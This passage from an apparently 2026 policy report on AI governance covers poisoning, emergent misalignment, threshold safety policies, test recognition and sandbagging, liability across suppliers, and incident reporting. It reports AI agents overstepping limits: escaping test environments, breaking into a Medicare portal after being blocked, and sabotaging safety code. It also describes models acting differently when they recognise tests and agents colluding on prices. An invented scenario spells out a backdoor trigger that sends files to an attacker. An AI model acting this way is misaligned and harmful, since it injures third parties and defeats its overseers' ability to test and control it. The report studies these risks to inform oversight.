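That argument is weaker against requiring any measurement at all. A developer could add harmless marked documents to its raw data, imitating known kinds of poison, and count how many get through its filters. Graf and colleagues ran a similar trial from outside, with simulated pages and public software. A framework could require developers to run such a trial and report the result to the regulator or to customers. The result would apply only to kinds of poison that somebody had thought of, but a developer whose filter caught 6%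 of the samples would have to report that figure instead of writing only that it "screens data for poisoning". For models with downloadable weights, the framework could also call for a backdoor scan, reported with the scanner's known error rates.

Fine-tuning allows more control, because the datasets are smaller and the developer chooses each one. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking the provenance of generated data and testing the model that produced it for bad traits, since inspecting the text isn't enough. A developer that also keeps its earlier weights can restart from them if a dataset turns out to be poisoned.

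The reply fails for retrieval stores and agent memory, where ordinary software can provide most of the protection. The insurer can decide who may add documents, record the source and date of every entry, and keep old versions to restore if needed. It can also prevent a note based on one claimant's letter from affecting anyone else's claim. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes cryptographic signatures for memory entries. These would show who wrote a note and whether someone had changed it later, but not where its information came from, so the agent would have put a valid signature on the false note about Hill Garage.

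Article 15 and the Profile both describe data poisoning as an attack on training data. Article 15's general duty to resist outside manipulation would probably cover a false memory too, and the Profile suggests reassessing a model's risks after adding retrieval. But neither names poisoned memory or calls for any of these controls. OWASP's lists cover both poisoned memory and weaknesses in retrieval. The binding and best-known texts therefore name the kind of poisoning that is hardest to find and remove, but not the kinds that a company like the insurer could already address.

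## Capabilities nobody predicted

A model can surprise its developers even if nobody has tampered with it or its data. Researchers call this emergence, but they use the word for three things: an ability that appears as models get larger, a broad change in behaviour after training on a narrow task, and behaviour that appears in a group of agents but not in any single agent. Under their safety policies, companies mostly test single models for dangerous abilities. These tests have a reasonable chance of detecting an ability that appears with size, but are much less likely to detect a change in what a model is inclined to do or in how several agents behave together.

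### Abilities that appear with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities arrived like this, developers couldn't predict them in the next large model by testing small ones.

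Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer of n tokens is p^n. For an answer of 20 tokens, that gives:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 20 tokens are right |
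|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a long answer is scored all-or-nothing, a steady improvement from 90% to 99% accuracy per token can look like a leap from usual failure to usual success. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed up under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored answers with partial credit, the improvement looked much smoother.

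This explains many of the jumps but doesn't make them harmless. A break-in that takes 20 correct steps fails if one of them is wrong, so a rise in the success rate from 12% to 82% is a real change in what an attacker can do. A smoother measure lets a developer predict the change, but only if the developer has picked the right task and measured it on smaller models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their general prediction error fell below a certain point, even with smoother scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists a sudden change in capabilities or tendencies as models scale among the limitations of its assessment.

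### Narrow training, broad change

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, they classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

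In a control experiment, the researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on this version stayed normal, so the code alone can't have caused the change. The most likely explanation is that the first model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write insecure code.

These researchers deliberately used bad data, which a careful developer would avoid. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to normal practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real training environments where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research,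 it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

The remedy that worked best was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating led to far less misbehaviour elsewhere.

In January 2026, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the original study, which reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. A follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, examined why the change spreads. The researchers could train a model to give bad advice only on medicine, for example, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training settled on general misbehaviour,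 which fitted the data more efficiently and was more stable. The researchers also note that experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict the original result.

There are reasons not to exaggerate this problem. A sinister answer to a provocative question isn't a harmful action, and OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples could largely restore a misaligned model. But somebody has to notice the problem first. The small insurer's fine-tuned model might sort claims letters as accurately as ever while becoming more willing to deceive customers. A test of its sorting would miss this, and so would a test of how well it can hack or help someone make a weapon, because the training has changed its inclinations but perhaps not its abilities.

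### Groups of agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 or more agents play a simple game. Two agents at a time picked names from a list and earned points if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, but the groups still settled on a shared name. Some names won much more often than others, even where agents had shown no preference when tested alone, so testing each agent separately would have missed the bias.

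Unpredicted capabilities can also matter commercially. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, reports that pricing agents in a simulated market kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. If two insurers let similar agents set their premiums, neither could discover the problem by testing its own agent alone.

Both experiments were simulations with models that developers have since replaced. The best recent evidence is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents did things together that METR thinks they couldn't have done alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a test prompted by the attack, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape its test environments or to contact agents from which OpenAI means to isolate them. The test covers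 group behaviour, but only among agents belonging to one company.

Many failures in systems with several agents are easier to predict. Nguyen and colleagues describe one agent that misreads a customer's number and a second that looks up the wrong account because it assumes the first was right. If each of five agents in a chain is right 95% of the time, and nobody checks their work, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time (0.95^5). Engineers can calculate that from tests of the single agents. They could not calculate the winning name in Ashery's game that way, so the only way to find such behaviour is to run the agents together. Few frameworks include such tests, and their coverage of multi-agent risks is low in general.

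### How a threshold policy works

AI developers have mainly responded to unpredictable abilities with threshold policies. A company names a domain in which a model could do severe harm, such as cyberattacks, and describes a level of ability that would make the harm realistic. It then tests its models for that ability and adds safeguards when a model reaches the level. The company doesn't have to predict when that will happen, and it commits to the safeguards before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect.

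The policy works only if the tests bring out a model's full ability. Testers may need to give the model better tools, more attempts or extra training, a process known as elicitation. Of the 12 company policies covered in an edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven included elicitation, eight included conditions for halting development, and all 12 explained how the company could change the policy.

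| Company | Latest version | Main domains | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High and Critical |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misaligned models in high-stakes settings | A separate threshold or argument for each risk |
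| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Tracked and Critical |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The text seems not to have changed since April 2025, but the company's practice has. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework and said that the company needed an approach extending beyond it. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. It had also introduced safety cases, written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular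 use. These practices are less binding than even a voluntary published threshold, because the company can drop them without amending any document.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) in February 2026. It now relies less on firm promises of specific safeguards and more on published goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that most of the information still comes from Anthropic. It also argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and the August risk report describes revised thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

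Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has gone the furthest towards earlier warnings. Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels below its critical ones. A model that reaches a tracked level triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the danger is critical. Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026, and no later revision had come to light by mid-November.

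### Whether "High" gave enough warning of "Critical"

OpenAI's cyber ratings are the best test so far of whether thresholds give enough notice. In February 2026, the company released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. The company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later. The move from High to Critical took about seven months, and the first public warning about Astra came 27 days before its release.

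A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI's ordinary tests were of limited use for judging whether a model meets either condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected some of the answers had been in the model's training data. The company then built a test from 20 newer flaws and asked experts to assess the model's attacks on a protected browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra built a complete attack that ran commands on the underlying computer.

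The rating led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and to keep its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI took these steps because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. By OpenAI's own measurements, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor.

But the warning about Astra came after OpenAI had built much of it. The Critical level requires safeguards during development because a model can do harm before its release, but testers can't discover that a model is Critical until they have a version to test. Until that summer, OpenAI had monitored the training and internal use it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model had tools.

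The High rating in February was the more useful warning, and OpenAI had seven months to act on it. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing, when it had rated no model Critical. Its policy mainly required safeguards before release, but they were needed during testing. After the attack, the company isolated much of its research computing and restarted its largest run in roughly six weeks. It could presumably have done this in the spring. The thresholds gave enough notice in this case, but the High level didn't require the company to act on it in its laboratories.

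It would be risky to count on another seven months, because one interval is weak evidence of how long the next will be. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company had used it to develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical, the same as Astra. Critical is the framework's highest level for cyber, so a more capable model could not be rated any higher.

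The wording of the cyber threshold also drew early criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis from April 2025, expressed moderate concern about the thresholds, especially in cyber, and criticized the framework for not specifying how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is difficult to apply for a different reason. The threshold is met when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, but that pace is visible only after several months of results. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold,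 though it called that assessment uncertain.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic's announcement came almost four months late. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A doubling lies well inside that interval, so the data could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

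Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, reasoning that it could help other developers go faster. Still, when a threshold relies on slow measurements, it is sensible to base decisions on expected models, because proof that progress had doubled would come only some time after it happened.

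### A list can't contain a danger nobody has thought of

All of these thresholds work only in domains that somebody has thought to name. A model could pass every test and still turn out to be very good at something harmful that is on no company's list.

Which risks a framework lists is also partly a choice. OpenAI removed manipulation from its framework in April 2025 and left it to its terms of service and its monitoring of users, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if, among other things, someone can measure it, which excludes dangers too new to have a test. The framework also lists subjects for research, including models that act alone for long periods or undermine safeguards, but sets no thresholds for them. The behaviour of July 2026 was therefore quite close to subjects OpenAI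 had listed without attaching any firm requirement.

The usual reply is that a policy can require a search as well as a list. OpenAI's original framework, which OpenAI (2023) published as a beta, included a continuing process to look for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The EU Code of Practice makes such a search part of its procedure. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks:

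- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must then look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health, safety and fundamental rights. This means considering what the model can do, what it tends to do and what its tools and surroundings allow. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of questions, partly to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. A company that finds a new risk must describe how it could lead to harm, estimate its likelihood and severity, and use criteria set in advance to decide whether it is acceptable.

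This is a good reply to the claim that a framework can cover only the dangers its drafters foresaw. It also makes an inconvenient subject harder for a company to drop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, though neither is a tracked category in the company's Preparedness Framework.

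The search has limits, though. Testers can try only some situations, and they tend to choose ones they find plausible. In the insecure-code study, experts failed to predict the result even after seeing the set-up. The company searches its own product and also decides how much risk is acceptable. The Commission sees its reports, but the public may get only a summary or nothing. The Code also doesn't cover companies such as the small insurer, even though connecting a model to new tools can reveal a new ability. Listing a risk doesn't guarantee that it will be prevented, either. Loss of control had been on the Code's list for a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

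NIST's AI RMF takes a similar approach for everybody else. One subcategory calls for ways to identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks, based partly on how a system performs in use. That covers unpredicted capabilities in principle, but the subcategory doesn't mention open-ended tests, tests of several agents together or new tests after fine-tuning. An organisation that only reviewed a list of known risks once a year could therefore claim to follow it.

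Anthropic is more candid about this problem in its August risk report. Its case that misalignment risk is low rests on eight claims, one of which is that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. An unforeseen danger would disprove that claim, but reviewers can at least see which claim to challenge.

### When models recognise a test

Both fixed and open-ended tests assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given a random pair, one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

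Recognition matters because it changes behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when their reasoning showed that they thought they were in a test. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of tests, and misbehaves at rate h₁ when it recognises one and h₂ when it doesn't. The measured rate is then

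m = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

If a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% means a rate of 5% when it thinks the situation is real. If testers see no misbehaviour in 300 runs, they can be about 95% confident that the rate in tests is below 1%, but that still allows a rate of up to 5% when the model thinks the situation is real. Nobody knows precisely what share of tests a model recognises, so testers can't simply correct for it.

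Tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave in deployment, because a model may behave worse when it infers that its environment is simulated. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after inferring that the internet around it was simulated.

Tests of ability are less vulnerable than tests of behaviour. A model can deliberately do badly, known as sandbagging, but it can't fake a break-in that it is unable to carry out. Astra's successful attacks are therefore solid evidence that it has reached a dangerous level. A low score is weaker evidence that a model hasn't, and a threshold policy relies on low scores whenever it lets a company continue without more safeguards. Developers can reduce the problem by training a model on the task to bring out abilities it may be hiding, but they have to know which task to choose.

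Astra's results in tests for good behaviour depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym exercises, with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had set its safeguards to observe only, so nothing blocked either model. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra did attack software projects outside its task. Astra may have recognised OpenAI's trap, or its training may have covered that kind of trap but not the kind of situation AISI built. Either way, its result in OpenAI's test is weak evidence of how it would respond to other kinds of temptation.

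Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it. They can also examine the model's internal activity. When Anthropic suppressed activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic's August 2026 report still lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

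The remaining check is to watch models while they do real work, where there is no test for them to recognise. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools inside the company. In the version it described in August, a serious alert called in staff, who had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. It can catch suspicious-looking behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but only after the behaviour has started.

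## Who is responsible when a failure crosses organisations

Several companies usually contribute to an AI product, and some failures happen only when their contributions are combined. The following case is invented, but each step resembles something researchers or attackers have already done.

An attacker publishes many web pages that read like programmers' notes. They describe a routine for sending a copy of any file with a certain header to a backup address, which the attacker owns. A popular conversion program adds that header to every scan it turns into text. A developer collects these pages with the rest of its training data. Its model learns the routine, and the header becomes the trigger of a backdoor. The developer then puts the weights on a hosting site for anyone to download.

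A software firm downloads the model and builds an agent that screens job applications. The firm connects the agent to another supplier's tool, which converts scanned documents to text and can send files to any web address. The agent passes its tests, and a clinic in Lyon buys it. Three months later, the tool supplier switches to the popular conversion program. When a nurse applies for a job there, the tool converts her passport, and the header appears at the top of the text. The agent sends the passport to the attacker, who takes out a loan in her name.

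| Party | What it could see | What it could change | What the main frameworks ask of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data (far too much to read) and the weights | Its data filters and the model | EU AI Act: documentation and a summary of training content, with exemptions for open models |
| Hosting site | The files and the account that uploaded them | Its scanner, and which files stay online | Almost nothing specific to AI |
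| Agent builder | The weights, its own code, and how the tool behaved during tests | Which tools the agent can call and where it can send files | EU AI Act: risk management, testing and logging for the whole system; AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 if it chooses |
| Tool supplier | Its own code and the files that pass through, but not the model | The conversion program, the sending function, and whether it announces updates | EU AI Act: a written agreement with the agent builder; OWASP: advice on securing tools |
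| Clinic | The agent's results and some logs | Whether to use the agent, and its own network limits | EU AI Act: follow the instructions, oversee the agent and keep logs; data protection law: keep applicants' data secure |
| Nurse | The job advertisement and perhaps a notice about AI | Nothing, once she has applied | Nothing |

Sheh and Geappen observe that the end-users of AI tend to carry the most risk with the least information and power to control it. This describes the clinic well, and the nurse is worse off because she never chose to use the system.

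### How everyone can comply

The nurse comes to harm only if the model contains the backdoor (B), the header appears (H), and the agent is able to send files to an unfamiliar address (S). The probability is

P(harm) = P(B) × P(H given B) × P(S given B and H)

The developer might be able to estimate the first factor. The tool supplier knows about the header but has no reason to think it matters, and the agent builder knows what the agent can send. Each can honestly rate its own part as low risk, since a standard header and a file-sharing function are each harmless on their own.

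*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes this as harm from combining authorised actions. It divides an agent into seven layers, such as the model, its memory and its tools, and offers a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof can hold only for controls that observe nothing outside their own layer. It also concerns only detection, and prevention is easier. If the agent builder lets the tool send files only to the clinic, S is zero and so is the whole product, even if nobody finds the backdoor.

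The best-known framework, NIST's AI RMF, gives the builder little reason to think about other companies' parts. Sheh and Geappen read it as mainly concerned with one organisation using one system, with supply chains mentioned in passing under "govern". NIST's Generative AI Profile covers suppliers in more detail, but from the viewpoint of a company checking its own suppliers. MeriTalk reported that participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 asked for clear responsibilities across vendors. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a bulletin of 2 November 2026, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

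From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require the agent builder, as the provider of a high-risk system, to manage the risks of the complete system. But the builder has never seen the model's training data, and the tool can change overnight, so the builder can only partly meet this duty. No one would have this duty if the same companies had built an agent to sort the clinic's general mail.

Better communication between the companies doesn't always solve the problem. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Irregular, whose test environment had wrongly connected Anthropic's models to the internet, made the same mistake with OpenAI's models, one of which found credentials and used them to operate a real website. These specialist companies were working together directly, whereas some of the five companies in the nurse's case have never heard of each other.

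### Whether contracts and liability law are enough

The strongest reply is that shared responsibility isn't a new problem. A car contains parts from hundreds of suppliers, and carmakers manage the risk of failures through contracts, insurance and the threat of lawsuits. Frameworks don't need to assign every duty if the law already determines who pays.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the nurse can claim full compensation from the clinic, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the leak. She doesn't have to work out which of the five companies caused it. The clinic can then try to recover a share of the compensation from any other company responsible under the GDPR.

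The EU's new product liability rules help her less, because they cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and a fraudulent loan probably falls outside them. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and count software as a product. They let people claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. The Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025.

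Contracts are weaker here because they bind only the companies that sign them. The clinic has a contract with the agent builder, which may have one with the tool supplier. The builder's only agreement with the developer is probably the licence that comes with the download, and such licences usually disclaim all warranties. The nurse has no contract with any of the software companies. Many business contracts require a supplier to report a breach within 24 to 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *Cyber Incident Response*, but the supplier owes that notice only to its customer.

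Liability can replace a risk assessment only if it also influences decisions before the harm. It does this well when a company can foresee that it will pay for a particular failure. A carmaker tests its brakes because it knows that brakes fail and that courts will trace the failure to it. None of the five companies had reason to foresee this combination, and tracing it afterwards would require the tool supplier's update history, the agent's logs and tests on the weights. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, argues that organisations sharing a system need from one another comparable accounts of what an agent did, which limit it crossed and what followed. Without such accounts, the clinic may have to pay for a fault it can't prove was somebody else's.

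The reply therefore works for compensation, at least where personal data is involved, but it gives much less reason to think that anyone will have examined the combination in advance. It would be stronger if courts regularly held agent builders liable for leaving unnecessary permissions switched on, since builders can switch them off without knowing anything about backdoors.

### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

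Article 25 contains the Act's main rules on responsibility along the value chain for high-risk systems. Its first part decides when someone other than the original provider takes over the provider's duties. A distributor, deployer or other company becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk; or
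- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

In the nurse's case, the agent builder is the provider because it sells the agent for recruitment. If the clinic had instead bought a general office agent and told it to rank applicants, the clinic would have changed the agent's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. Its duties would then have included writing technical documentation and assessing the system's conformity with the Act. A small clinic might not realise it had taken on these duties.

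The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and hand over the necessary information. Under Article 25, however, it doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the clinic with all the provider's duties and little of the information it needs to perform them. The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its product used in recruitment, but it also gives every seller of a general-purpose agent a good reason to add that sentence.

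Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a tool, service or component "used or integrated" in it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. In the nurse's case, it could have required the supplier to give notice before changing its conversion program, which would have given the builder a chance to repeat its tests. Even then, the tests might have missed the leak unless someone was checking where files went.

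Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this duty, but makers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the models under an open licence. It isn't obvious how a developer would make an agreement with everyone who downloads its model. These rules barely cover the hosting site, because the Act's duties for distributors apply to high-risk systems and the site offered only a model.

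### When the agent chooses the tool

Article 25 works best when the builder selects its suppliers before the sale. Suppose the builder's agent searches a public registry and picks a conversion tool each time it needs one. The word "used" suggests the supplier agreement should cover the chosen tool too. But the builder can't have a written agreement with a company it hasn't heard of, and the agent may need the tool within seconds.

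On a strict reading, the builder must limit the agent to exempt open-source tools and suppliers that have signed an agreement. This would be safer, but it would remove much of the point of letting an agent search. Oddly, the agent could use an anonymous programmer's free tool without an agreement, but not an established company's paid tool. The builder would still have to assess the risks of both.

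The rule on substantial modification is harder to apply. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the builder documents in advance that the agent will choose tools, the builder can argue that each new tool is a planned change. The Act has a similar exemption for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined the changes beforehand. But a builder that states only that "the agent may use other tools" has determined very little. An agent that uses three tools from a registry of 100 has 161,700 possible combinations, and the builder will have tested only a few.

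If a new tool does count as a substantial modification, it is unclear who is responsible for it, because Article 25 refers to companies and people who modify a system, and here the agent added the tool. The most sensible reading is that the builder remains responsible, because it designed the agent to make such choices. If the clinic had switched on the registry search against the builder's instructions, the clinic could well have become the provider. No court has ruled on either situation.

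### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in Australia. The site's owner had no part in the test the agent was running.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account, then read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. The portal held no patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas,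 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer".

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of past runs. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the incident, by emailing a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

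OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explanation has some merit, since a warning with few facts and no clear timeline can do more harm than good, as *Cyber Incident Response* points out. But anyone could have exploited the portal's flaw in the meantime. A two-line message in August naming the server would have let the agency start looking for the flaw. A 72-hour notice clause in a supplier's contract would have required notice by about 15 August.

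Existing criminal law hasn't settled the matter either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but there is little evidence for this. The police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no one can tell how far existing laws on computer intrusion would have applied. Unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence in Australia if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI had that intent and knowledge. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who studies existential risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing existing computer intrusion laws before writing new ones.

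### Who has to tell the victim

Data breach laws mostly place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. This makes sense for ordinary intrusions, because the intruder won't report them. Under the GDPR, the clinic would in most cases have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak. It would also have to tell the nurse without undue delay if the risk to her was high. In the Medicare case, the intruder's operator was a known company that could have reported the break-in, but the law gave it no clear duty to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament in October that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

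Rules written for AI often direct reports to governments. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, also defines incident reporting as formal notice to a government body. The nurse would learn of her leak from such a report only if the authority passed it on.

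The October 2026 incident practices do better on this point. They recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target, and giving their response teams timelines and transcripts, according to National Law Review. NIST, NSA and CISA also want developers to set up a channel for receiving incident reports from outsiders. In the Medicare breach, following the practices would have meant contacting Services Australia directly and giving it a full account of what the agent did. OpenAI did offer a briefing and supporting evidence in its email. But National Law Review's summary gives no deadline for telling affected parties, so a developer could follow that recommendation and still take weeks. The bodies it lists for government reports are American, so reporting to them would be little help to an Australian victim. The practices also may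 not cover the nurse, because their definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by a deliberate backdoor or by prompt injection.

Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga executive whose opinion piece TechRadar published on 3 December 2026, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Mitiga sells threat detection and incident response for cloud systems, so it gains customers if organisations conclude that they can't wait for a developer's warning. The Medicare case still supports that conclusion, because Services Australia would have known nothing about it without OpenAI's email. But the agencies were writing mainly for developers, and guidance for potential victims would need to cover other things, such as how to recognise an agent in server logs and whom to call at the company that runs it. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) had already made securing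 third parties from malicious agents one of its three pillars.

Australia plans to require AI companies to report incidents. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, and Albanese said they included mandatory reporting. However, recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties, and is considering a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. HeadTopics reports that companies which report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This should encourage them to report, but it could also reduce their incentive to prevent incidents.

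The length of the reporting period is undecided. If the period starts when the company discovers what its agent has done, even a 24-hour limit would have left Services Australia uninformed for the first 54 of the 83 days.

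## Extending the old frameworks or writing new ones

Australia is responding to the Medicare breach with a new law. In the United States, NIST has tried to find out how much of the existing security guidance still works for agents. It published a request for information on 8 January 2026 and received more than 80 substantive replies from companies, trade associations, researchers and campaign groups. The respondents largely agree on which controls agents need. The harder questions are which document should set out those controls and whether anyone should have to follow it.

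### What NIST asked and what it heard

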